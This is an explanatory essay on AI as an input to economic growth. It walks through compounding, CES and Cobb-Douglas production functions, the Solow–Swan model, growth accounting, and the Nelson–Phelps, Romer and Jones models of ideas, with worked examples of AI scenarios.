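# Intelligence as an input to economic growth

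## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Economic growth is the rise, over years and decades, in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. Thinking has always been one of its inputs, since engineers design machines, managers arrange work and researchers look for better methods. AI systems now do a growing part of this cognitive work (work done by thinking rather than by a body or machine acting on things), and people disagree widely about what happens to growth if such work becomes cheap and plentiful. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) find that forecasts above 10 per cent are common among people in the AI industry. Critics such as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama,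 in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argue that a lack of intelligence is not what limits growth.

### Growth rates and compounding

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services an economy produces in a year for final use. Dividing GDP by the population gives output per person, which is close to average income because what buyers pay for output becomes someone's wages, profit or rent. Total output and output per person grow at different rates when the population changes. If output per person rises by 2 per cent a year and the population by half a per cent, total output rises by about 2.5 per cent. Forecasts about AI mostly concern total output, while the long historical series usually show output per person. In rich countries, where populations grow slowly, the difference between the two growth rates is small compared with the growth rates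 in dispute.

Growth compounds, meaning each year's increase builds on the last. At an annual growth rate g, income after T years is (1 + g)^T times what it was. Moll and Imas recommend first guessing how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that guess implies. If incomes double in that time, growth is 4.7 per cent a year, since 2^(1/15) is about 1.047. A tenfold rise needs 16.6 per cent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make incomes a hundred times today's.

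| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Economists who study the fastest scenarios often call growth of 30 per cent a year or more "explosive". At ordinary growth rates, dividing 70 by the rate in per cent gives roughly the number of years an economy takes to double in size. This works well at 2 per cent but is too low at 30 per cent, where it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

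The benchmark for judging whether growth could speed up is the American record. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) plotted output per person in the United States over 150 years and found that a line rising by 2 per cent a year fits it remarkably well, though growth was faster in some decades and slower in others. At that pace, income grows roughly twentyfold in 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during that period, but none seems to have changed the long-run rate, as Jones (2026) notes in a passage from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). That is a reason to doubt that automating intelligence will speed up growth soon, though Jones still thinks it quite possible that it will speed up growth.

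It is unclear what the steady line implies for the next technology. Great inventions may not accelerate growth. Or growth may have needed a series of them just to stay at 2 per cent, in which case AI might be the next in the series; Jones calls this the "business as usual" scenario. The line also covers only 150 years, a short stretch of economic history. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, point out that world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so a constant rate is recent and may not be permanent.

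### How inputs become output

To go beyond extrapolating a line, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The simplest has two inputs, labour (L, hours of work) and capital (K, the machines, buildings and software made to produce other things). It usually has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, much as adding a second, identical bakery doubles the bread.

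Adding more of one input while the others stay fixed brings diminishing returns. Four bakers with one oven gain a lot from a second oven, less from a third and almost nothing from a tenth. The tenth oven works as well as the second, but no baker is free to fill it.

An input's cost share, written s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. In competitive markets, it also measures how much output responds to a little more of the input, because firms keep buying an input until the last unit earns only what it costs. If capital receives a third of all income, for example, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a third of 1 per cent. Capital's share is usually written α, and a third is a typical value.

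Inputs don't account for all growth. Total factor productivity (TFP), usually written A, is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital leave unexplained, and economists get its growth rate by subtraction:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

where Y is output. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, with α at a third. Capital explains 1 point of the growth and labour two-thirds of a point, which leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Better technology is in that remainder, but so are better management, workers moving to jobs that suit them, and plain errors of measurement. By Jones's reckoning TFP supplied about 1.3 of the 2 percentage points a year by which American output per person has grown since the 1950s. It has slowed, too: in the private business sector it grew by 1.1 per cent a year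 from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 per cent afterwards.

Cost shares can be used to estimate how small changes in an input affect output. The effect of a large change, such as a tenfold rise in one input, depends on how easily that input can replace the others, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to that of capital, firms shift towards capital, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour rises. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, and production needs both. They are substitutes if σ is above 1, and enough of one can make up for having little or none of the other.

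The standard formula with this property built in is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ it is

Y = A × [ s·X₁^ρ + (1 − s)·X₂^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, averages the results weighted by the inputs' cost shares, raises that average to the power 1/ρ, and multiplies by TFP (A). X₁ and X₂ are measured relative to their starting amounts, so each begins at 1, and s is the cost share of X₁ at that starting point. When σ is 1, the formula becomes A × X₁^s × X₂^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

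To see how much σ matters, suppose the two inputs start with equal cost shares and X₁ rises tenfold while X₂ and A stay fixed.

| σ | Output afterwards | Output if X₁ rose without limit | Share of spending on X₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 times | 1 times | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit | 76% |
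| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times | no limit | 91% |

In the row for 0.5, the first tenfold rise in X₁ takes output most of the way to a ceiling that more X₁ cannot raise, and spending shifts away from X₁ as it becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to tasks instead of inputs and find that with σ below 1, infinite output of one task still gives only finite output overall. They call such essential tasks weak links.

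The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers within a task is easily confused with the elasticity between tasks. A machine may replace a worker perfectly in one task, such as typing a letter, while the tasks themselves remain complements, since a typed letter is no use if nobody delivers it. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that σ, the elasticity between capital and labour across the whole economy, is 1 or lower today. Much of the argument about growth is over whether AI would change that figure.

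### Four ways more intelligence could raise output

"More intelligence" can enter these formulas in several places. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as capital, as "synthetic labor" and as a general-purpose technology. AI can be all three at once, but the mechanisms differ, and so do their limits.

AI can be treated as extra labour. A system that drafts contracts or writes software adds to L, much as if more people had come to work. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Unlike immigrants, robots don't count in the population, so whatever they produce raises output per person directly. Doubling effective labour in a Cobb-Douglas economy where α is a third raises output by only 59 per cent at first, because the same machines and buildings now have to serve twice the workforce. Output doubles once investment has doubled the capital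 stock too.

AI is also a new kind of capital. Firms build it by investing and replace it as it wears out or goes out of date. They can make more of it out of this year's output, which they can't do with people. This changes how diminishing returns apply. The tenth oven was useless because there was no baker to use it. If ovens could do a baker's work, or if the same money could buy either, the shortage would never arise and capital could go on accumulating. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, accept in theory that automation, the switch of a task from human labour to capital, can stop labour from limiting growth. Their doubts are about how much of the economy automation would cover, and how soon.

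Faster discovery affects growth through A. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones observes that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas a single vaccine design can serve billions of people. So if AI could do the work of researchers, the gain from each discovery would not have to be divided among its users. It is a separate question how many more discoveries would come from more research effort, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating research but not production might not transform growth.

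That leaves faster adoption of what is already known. Many farms, firms and governments use methods well behind the best available, and AI could help them catch up by giving advice, adapting techniques to local conditions or drawing up plans. This requires no new ideas, and the potential gain is large, especially in poor countries. But implementation, the step from knowing how to do something to having it done at scale, also involves money, construction, permission, organisation and politics. AI helps with some of these much more than with others.

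### Binding constraints, level effects and growth effects

The phrase "binding constraint", which comes up constantly in this debate, has a fairly exact meaning. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) brought it into the study of growth as advice for governments of developing countries, which were receiving long lists of recommended reforms but had the political strength for only a few. In the paper's mathematics, every distortion in the economy has a number, λ, equal to the gain in welfare from easing it slightly, leaving aside knock-on effects elsewhere. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ, and a reformer who starts there gets the most benefit for the effort.

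The most binding constraint differs between countries and need not be the problem that looks worst. Hausmann and colleagues note that a country with a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing might gain almost nothing from abolishing it if the country lacks projects worth investing in, rather than the savings to pay for them. To find the most binding constraint, they start with three possible causes of low investment (poor returns, returns that investors cannot keep, and expensive finance) and trace each one back to something more specific.

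For the question of AI and growth, the binding constraint is the input or obstacle whose easing would currently raise output most. Other inputs can still be worth increasing. In the worked case above with σ at 0.5, the tenfold rise in X₁ nearly doubled output, though X₁ was no scarcer than X₂ to begin with. More of a non-binding input adds nothing only when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. The binding constraint can also change as inputs grow. After that tenfold rise, another 1 per cent of X₁ adds about 0.09 per cent to output, while another 1 per cent of X₂ adds 0.91 per cent.

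A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If an economy growing at 2 per cent a year adopts a technology that, over ten years, lifts output 20 per cent above where it would have been, growth averages 3.9 per cent during that decade and then falls back to 2. The economy stays 20 per cent richer than it would have been, permanently. If a different change instead raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent for good, the economy is only 10 per cent ahead of its old path after ten years, and it needs nearly 19 years to overtake the first economy. After a century it is about 2.7 times as rich as it would have been.

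For the first decade, then, the one-time gain looks like the bigger acceleration, so a few years of fast growth cannot show which kind is under way. Even several decades may not be enough. Rising schooling lifted American growth for much of the twentieth century, but Jones still counts it as a temporary source because years of education cannot keep rising forever.

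## Labour and capital in the first growth models, 1956–1965

Robert Solow in the United States and Trevor Swan in Australia separately published a model in 1956 in which the distinction between level effects and growth effects was central. Solow's version became the standard one. Dimand and Spencer recount in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2009) that Solow later reminded an audience that Swan's article also contained the essentials.

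The growth theory of the time, developed by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Steady growth is then possible only if the saving rate happens to equal the capital used per unit of output multiplied by the growth rate of the labour force. Otherwise, the economy ends up with idle workers or idle machines. The theory also implied that a poor country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow recalled that this had sounded implausible to him. His 1956 article, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, dropped the fixed proportions and allowed firms to substitute capital for labour.

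### The Solow–Swan model

In its usual textbook form, the model starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = K^α × (E × L)^(1−α)

Here E stands for technology, measured by how much it multiplies the work of each person, and E × L is called effective labour. TFP is E^(1−α), so if E grows by 2 per cent a year and α is a third, TFP grows by 1.33 per cent a year. That is close to the American figures Jones gives.

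People save and invest a fraction ι of output each year, while a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out:

change in K = ι × Y − δ × K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, ι × (Y/K) − δ. The number of workers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

Suppose capital is growing faster than effective labour. Because of diminishing returns, output grows more slowly than capital, so each unit of capital has less output behind it to pay for new investment, and the growth of capital slows. If capital is growing more slowly than effective labour, the same process runs in reverse. Either way the economy approaches a steady state, in which capital, output and effective labour all grow at the rate n + g and the ratio of capital to output stays constant:

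K/Y = ι / (n + g + δ)

If the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year (n), technology improves by 2 per cent (g), capital wears out at 5 per cent (δ) and the saving rate is 24 per cent, the capital stock settles at three years' output. Of the 24 per cent of output invested, 15 points replace worn-out capital, 3 equip new workers and 6 keep capital growing in step with technology.

The effect of saving is easiest to see in a version of the production function that McQuinn and Whelan (2006), in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, use:

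Y/L = E × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

With α at a third, the exponent is a half, so output per worker is E times the square root of the capital–output ratio. If people raise their saving rate from 24 to 30 per cent, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.75, and output per worker ends up 12 per cent higher than it would have been. Its growth rate jumps from 2 per cent to about 2.7, then falls back to 2. Doubling the saving rate would raise output per worker by 41 per cent, again only once. More saving cannot keep growth high because each extra machine adds less output than the last but wears out just as fast.

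The gap between the actual and the steady-state ratio closes at a rate of (1−α)(n + g + δ) a year. With these numbers that is 5.3 per cent, a half-life of 13 years. McQuinn and Whelan estimated the rate from data on 96 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found about 7 per cent, a half-life of ten years. Earlier studies often found 2 per cent, a half-life of 35 years, but many of them assumed that technology improves equally fast in every country. McQuinn and Whelan show that this assumption biases the estimate downwards.

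The model does not explain what causes lasting growth. If E stops rising, output per worker eventually stops rising too, but nothing in the equations determines how fast E rises. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes technology in this model as "falling from the sky". An economist can use the model to work out what would follow if AI made E grow faster, but not to judge whether AI would do so. That would require including research as an input, which economists did later.

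### Growth accounting and the residual

In 1957 Solow measured how much capital and the residual, total factor productivity (TFP), each contributed to the growth of American output per hour, which had doubled between 1909 and 1949. Extra capital accounted for about one-eighth of the increase, less than he had expected, and he attributed the other seven-eighths to technical change "in the broadest sense".

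Moses Abramovitz had reached a similar result for a longer period. In *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956), he compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net output per person roughly quadrupled. Capital per person tripled, but hours worked per person fell slightly. Because labour earned about three-quarters of all income, combined inputs per person rose by only 14 per cent. Weighting the inputs by their values in the 1870s raised this to 44 per cent, still a small part of the growth in output. Abramovitz called the unexplained remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

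Abramovitz listed some sources of growth that the statistics missed. Work had shifted from teenagers and the elderly to people in their most productive years, but statisticians counted every hour equally. They also did not count spending on education, health and research as investment, though it raised later output. The economy had also become much larger, which allowed more specialisation. Abramovitz still thought that a "huge area" would remain to be explained after all such corrections.

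Later work divided the residual into parts. In his lecture, Solow quotes Edward Denison's estimates for American business output, which grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1929 and 1982.

| Source of growth, 1929–1982 | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| More labour, at a constant level of education | 25% |
| Better-educated workers | 16% |
| More capital | 12% |
| Labour and capital moving to better uses | 11% |
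| Economies of scale | 11% |
| Advance of knowledge | 34% |
| Other influences | −9% |

Knowledge is the largest entry, but it is itself a residual. Solow also thought the figure for economies of scale was very uncertain. The accounts do not give a separate total for cognitive work. An engineer's salary falls under labour, her degree under education, and the lasting value of her designs mostly under knowledge.

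A factor's share in growth accounting also doesn't measure how much growth it causes. In the steady state with 2 per cent growth in output per worker, capital contributes 0.67 percentage points in the accounts and total factor productivity contributes 1.33. But capital per worker grows only because technology improves, so without technical progress both contributions would be zero.

The accounts may also understate capital because of what Solow called embodiment. A new technique often needs new equipment, so the pace of investment limits how quickly the technique comes into use. Solow had built a model of this by 1958, but Denison concluded that it explained nothing extra. Edward Wolff later found that, in seven rich countries between 1880 and 1979, TFP grew fastest where investment was fastest. Solow found this somewhat encouraging, but conceded that rapid technical progress might have caused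 the investment by making it more profitable. If embodiment matters, a burst of ideas from AI would raise output only as fast as firms could replace their equipment.

### Doubling cognitive work once

To apply the model to AI, split labour into cognitive work, C, and physical work, P, and give each of the three inputs a cost share of one third:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × C^(1/3) × P^(1/3)

The equal shares are only for illustration. Suppose AI doubles the amount of cognitive work overnight, at no cost, and nothing else changes. Output immediately rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. Because people save a constant fraction of output, investment rises too, and capital grows until it returns to its old ratio to output. Since K then rises in proportion to Y, output becomes proportional to the square root of C, and the total gain is a factor of 2^(1/2), or 41 per cent.

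| Time since the doubling | Output compared with the old path | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 26% higher | 2.7% |
| 13 years | 34% higher | 2.3% |
| 26 years | 38% higher | 2.1% |
| Long run | 41% higher | 2.0% |

An abrupt doubling is unrealistic. If cognitive work instead doubles gradually over ten years, output per person grows by about 4.7 per cent a year during that decade.

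The size of the gain depends on cognitive work's share of income and on how much cognitive work increases. If cognitive work earned half of all income and physical work a sixth, the same doubling would raise output by 41 per cent at first and 68 per cent once capital had adjusted. If cognitive work, physical work and capital each earned a third, a thousandfold rise in cognitive work would raise output tenfold at first and about 32-fold after capital adjusted. A level effect can therefore be very large, and a supply of AI that kept doubling would keep raising output. These results assume that σ is 1, and a lower σ would cap the gains.

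### When capital can do the work itself

The doubling example does not explain where the extra cognitive work comes from. If AI is capital, firms can add to this work every year by buying more AI. Solow ruled out this source of labour in a footnote to his 1956 article: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." The assumption matters because the supply of labour then grows at the rate n however much people save.

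Suppose AI can do all cognitive work but no physical work. Once AI has far outgrown the human supply, the income that used to go to cognitive work goes to capital, whose share rises from one third to two-thirds. Returns to capital still diminish, but less sharply, with a doubling of capital raising output by 59 per cent instead of 26. Doubling the saving rate would eventually raise output per person fourfold instead of by 41 per cent. Technical progress also has a larger effect, because the investment it makes possible adds to the supply of cognitive work as well as the stock of machines. With TFP still growing at 1.33 per cent a year, output per person grows by 4 per cent a year in the steady state instead of 2, though the adjustment has a half-life of about 21 years.

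If machines can do the physical work as well, diminishing returns to capital can disappear. Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case in which capital and labour are perfect substitutes:

Y = a × K + b × L

A unit of capital produces *a* units of output a year, however much capital there already is, and a worker produces *b*. As capital accumulates, workers' share of income falls towards zero and the growth rate approaches *ι* × *a* − *δ*, where *ι* is the saving rate and *δ* is the depreciation rate. The saving rate now affects growth permanently, even without technical progress.

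| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | Growth if people save 24% | Growth if people save 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 7% | 19% |
| 1 | 19% | 43% |

The growth rate in the first entry is no higher than that of total output in the Solow–Swan example. Replacing labour removes the limit on growth through saving, but rapid growth also requires machines that quickly produce as much as it takes to duplicate them. If technology keeps raising a, the growth rate keeps rising.

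Output per worker can rise without limit, even without technical progress, when capital and labour are imperfect substitutes. This happens in one of Solow's 1956 examples, where the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2 and people save enough. Solow was sceptical of growth theories that relied on such a result. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, he objected that constant returns to capital are a "highly special, pinpoint assumption" and that approximately constant returns are not enough. This is a serious objection to a Cobb-Douglas model in which α has to be exactly 1. It has less force against models of substitution between machines and workers, where any σ above 1 is enough if saving is sufficiently high, though today's σ is no higher than 1.

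Rising wages could bring about the change even if robots never became cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can buy a robot that does everything a worker does, but at first find it too expensive. If capital's share of income, α, is a third, robots become worth building when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $1 million and capital per worker is $250,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year, firms start to buy robots after 35 years.

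Land and other natural resources could bring back diminishing returns, because saving can't produce more of them. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income at about 5 per cent. If that share stays constant while machines take over all the work, saving alone can no longer sustain growth, as Solow's objection implies. Technical progress still can, and it raises growth far more than it did before automation. With a constant population and TFP growing at 1.33 per cent a year, steady-state growth is 27 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. But the economy approaches that rate very slowly. Starting from a capital stock of three years' output and a saving rate of 24 per cent, growth is about 4 per cent a year at first and about 9 per cent after 44 years.

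## Ideas become an input, 1966–1995

From the 1960s onwards, economists tried to explain where better techniques come from and how they spread, which the Solow–Swan model had left unexplained. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with the spread of techniques already discovered.

### Schooling and the speed of adoption

At the time, growth theorists who included education usually treated it as a multiplier on labour, so that a graduate might count as one and a half unschooled workers. Nelson and Phelps thought education was especially important in jobs that keep changing. Running a power saw takes much the same skills from year to year, but a farm or factory manager has to keep deciding which new methods to adopt.

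Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American agriculture, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. These farmers could learn more from farm journals and the Department of Agriculture's advice, and were less likely to adopt a bad idea. A farmer who learned little from the journals was wise to wait until a better-educated friend had tried the technique successfully. Nelson and Phelps conceded that some of the correlation might be spurious, since progressive and prosperous families could also afford more schooling for their children.

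To put this into a formula, let E be the technology in use and B the level it would reach if everyone adopted the best known techniques at once. Then

change in E = c × (B − E)

where c, the speed of adoption, rises with the schooling of the people in a position to innovate. B grows at a constant rate g, which nothing in the model affects. If c is 0.04, adopters close 4 per cent of the gap each year while new discoveries keep widening it. The two balance when the gap, as a fraction of E, equals g/c. With g at 2 per cent, technology in use settles at two-thirds of the best known level.

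Suppose more schooling doubles c to 0.08. Technology in use then settles at four-fifths of the best known level, a gain of 20 per cent. Its growth rate jumps from 2 to 4 per cent and then falls back to 2, with half of the adjustment complete in about seven years. In this model, schooling therefore raises the level of technology in use but not its long-run growth rate, which depends only on g.

The return to education is also higher when technology advances faster. Doubling c from 0.04 raises E by 11 per cent in the long run if g is 1 per cent, and by 33 per cent if g is 4 per cent. If discovery stopped, the long-run gain would be zero, because even slow adopters would eventually catch up. In the standard production function, by contrast, educated workers remain more productive even when technology stands still. Nelson and Phelps concluded that simply inserting schooling into that function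 might be a "gross misspecification".

In Nelson and Phelps's model, intelligence raises output by helping people find out about new methods and judge them, so that the methods are implemented sooner. The model leaves out other obstacles to implementation, such as a lack of money for new equipment. Where those obstacles cause most of the delay, better schooling would raise c only slightly.

### Growth through skill

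In 1988, the economist Robert Lucas published a model in which skill is the source of lasting growth. People in the model divide their time between working and learning, and their skill grows at a rate proportional to the time they spend learning, however skilled they already are. If full-time study raised skill by 10 per cent a year and people spent a fifth of their time studying, skill would grow by 2 per cent a year for ever. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer* that nobody in the model invents anything.

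Paul Romer, whose dissertation Lucas had helped to supervise, objected to this kind of model in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). People have only so many years to learn, and their skills die with them. Skill can grow without limit only if it includes knowledge that outlives the people who hold it. Romer thought economists should model that knowledge separately, because it behaves differently from skill.

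### Romer's model of ideas

Romer started from three premises: that better instructions for combining raw materials are central to growth, that people produce many of these instructions in the hope of profit, and that the instructions are nonrival, so people can reuse them at no further cost.

A skill such as the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design is different because it can be copied for almost nothing. A trained AI model resembles a design in this respect, though every running copy needs its own share of computing hardware, which is rival.

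Nonrivalry leads to increasing returns, which Romer illustrated with a maker of computer disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year, for a total capacity of 2 million megabytes. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles that to 4 million with no further design work. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours, they might have designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling every input, including design hours, would then triple the capacity to 6 million megabytes.

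If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales cover production workers' wages and the interest on the factory but leave nothing to pay the engineers who designed the drive. Solow had avoided this problem by treating technology as free to everyone. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow treated it as an accidental by-product of investment.

In Romer's model, firms pay for new designs because they expect monopoly profit. A patent lets a firm charge more than its production cost, and firms bid up the price of a design until the profit just covers the interest on that price. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a design that costs $1 million has to earn $50,000 a year above production costs indefinitely. If AI cut the cost of the design to $100,000, a profit of $5,000 a year would be enough, and firms could afford to develop products for much smaller markets.

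A patent, however, gives an inventor only part of an idea's value. Competitors cannot legally sell the patented product, but they can study the patent application and use what they learn in their own inventions without paying the inventor. As a result, the market in Romer's model puts too little skilled labour into research.

The growth rate comes from Romer's equation for new ideas. Let E now be the stock of ideas, measured by how much they multiply each person's work, and let R be the number of researchers, or more exactly the amount of human capital in research. Then

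change in E = q × R × E, so growth of E = q × R

where q is a constant for how productive research is. Each researcher's output rises in proportion to the ideas already known. An engineer today may have no more years of training than one a century ago, but can draw on everything that engineers have worked out since. A constant number of researchers is therefore enough to keep growth going for ever, and doubling the number doubles the growth rate. Anything that draws more skilled people into research, such as a larger market, has a growth effect.

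Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth depended on the exact form of this equation, calling it "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the form partly because it made the mathematics easier, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking. He also left laboratories, equipment and physical labour out of his model of research, an assumption he called extreme.

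Jones later noticed that if a constant research effort keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate, as the equation assumes, growth continues even when ideas are rival. Romer's result therefore doesn't depend on his most important insight, that ideas are nonrival. Nonrivalry becomes essential once ideas get harder to find.

### More researchers without faster growth

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared Romer's prediction with historical data. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, the American growth rate would have risen about fivefold.

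Growth in American output per person hardly changed. Jones fitted a trend to output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The projection was slightly too high, but within about 5 per cent of the true figure. TFP growth after 1960 had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

Growth varies so much from year to year that these comparisons are imprecise. Jones estimates that average American growth could have been as much as 1.9 percentage points higher after 1950 than before 1929 without the difference being statistically detectable. A fivefold rise in growth would far exceed that margin. Treating the rich countries as one research community doesn't make Romer's equation fit the data either, because research effort rose in all four countries Jones examined.

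Jones also tested models in which capital, broadly defined to include skills, has constant returns, so that a permanent rise in investment raises growth permanently. In data from rich countries, investing an extra percentage point of output each year eventually raised output by about 1 per cent, nearly all of it within six years. This is a rise in the level of output, not in its long-run growth rate, and is roughly the size that the Solow–Swan model implies. Capital in these economies still needed human labour, so the result does not rule out a permanent rise in growth if machines could do all the work.

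### The idea production function

Jones kept most of Romer's model, including the profit-seeking inventors, but changed the equation for new ideas. In the general form that Jones and Vollrath, in *Introduction to Economic Growth*, a textbook, use, the idea production function is

change in E = q × R^λ × E^φ

The exponent λ is between 0 and 1 and allows for duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. Jones and Vollrath call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

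The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Ideas such as calculus and the laser made later research more productive, which pushes φ up. But researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, which pushes φ down. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel. Romer's equation is the case where λ and φ both equal 1.

To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by E:

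growth of E = q × R^λ / E^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas makes each further percentage improvement harder, even where φ is positive. The growth rate is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of E, so

long-run growth of E = λ × growth of R / (1 − φ)

Researchers cannot outnumber the population, so their number cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely. If research depends on people, long-run productivity growth is λn/(1 − φ), where n is population growth. Output per person grows at the same rate once capital has adjusted. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It comes from research but lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing.

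A simple example shows why constant research effort is not enough to sustain growth. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, a fixed group of researchers might produce 100 new ideas every year. That is growth of 10 per cent when people know 1,000 ideas, but only 1 per cent when they know 10,000. The growth rate of the stock of ideas continues to fall towards zero as the stock gets larger.

The value of φ therefore matters a great deal, as the following table shows for λ at 1.

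| φ | Long-run growth of ideas if researchers increase by 1% a year | Long-run effect of doubling the number of researchers once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Romer) | Growth keeps accelerating | Growth rate doubles for good |
| 0.5 | 2% | Stock of ideas 4 times as large |
| 0 | 1% | Stock of ideas 2 times as large |
| −1 | 0.5% | Stock of ideas 41% larger |
| −2 | 0.33% | Stock of ideas 26% larger |

The last row is close to the value for the whole economy in Jones's 2019 review, which is based on estimates that research productivity has been falling. With φ at −2, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same percentage improvement takes eight times as many researchers.

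Suppose that λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers has been growing by 6 per cent a year, which keeps ideas growing by 2 per cent. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then continues to grow by 6 per cent a year, growth of ideas immediately doubles to 4 per cent, as it would in Romer's model. But the extra discoveries use up easier opportunities, so growth falls to 2.8 per cent after ten years and 2.4 per cent after twenty, and eventually returns to 2 per cent. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives a formula for the long-run path in which the stock of ideas depends on the number of researchers raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), here one third. Since 2^(1/3) is 1.26, the economy ends up with 26 per cent more ideas than it would have had without the doubling.

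A lasting rise in growth requires research effort to grow faster. If effort starts to grow at a steady 25 per cent a year, growth of ideas rises from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent after five years and 6 per cent after ten, and eventually reaches about 8 per cent. At that rate, effort reaches about nine times its starting level after ten years, 87 times after twenty and 7,500 times after forty. No human population could supply that many researchers, and Jones's long-run formula excludes this case because it replaces the growth of R with n, the population growth rate.

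Many economists disliked the conclusion that research policy has no effect on long-run growth. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) and several other papers proposed that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, which spreads its researchers more thinly. If the number of products rises in proportion to the population, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at a steady rate. Growth then need not accelerate as the population grows, and a permanent research subsidy can still raise long-run growth.

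Jones replied that this result holds only if φ is exactly 1 within each product line and the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population while φ stays at 1, growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If the number of products grows faster, research on each product declines and long-run growth again depends on population growth.

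Population growth is hard to test as a cause of economic growth. Ideas cross borders, so a country with a stagnant population can still benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. Comparing countries therefore reveals little. Jones and Vollrath rely instead on long-run history, in which sustained growth in population and in income per person began at roughly the same time.

### AI researchers in these models

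Suppose AI causes a one-time, tenfold increase in the cognitive work available for research or for adopting new techniques, at no cost. Technology grew by 2 per cent a year before the increase. The table shows the results, assuming that AI work substitutes perfectly for human work in research and, in the Nelson and Phelps model, that c also rises tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4.

| Model | Result | Assumption behind the result |
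|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Phelps | Technology in use ends up 43% higher, growth returns to 2% | Cognitive work speeds up adoption but not discovery |
| Romer | Growth rises to 20% for good | φ is exactly 1 |
| Jones, with λ = 1 and φ = −2 | Growth jumps to 20%, then returns to 2%, technology ends up 2.2 times as advanced | Ideas keep getting harder to find |

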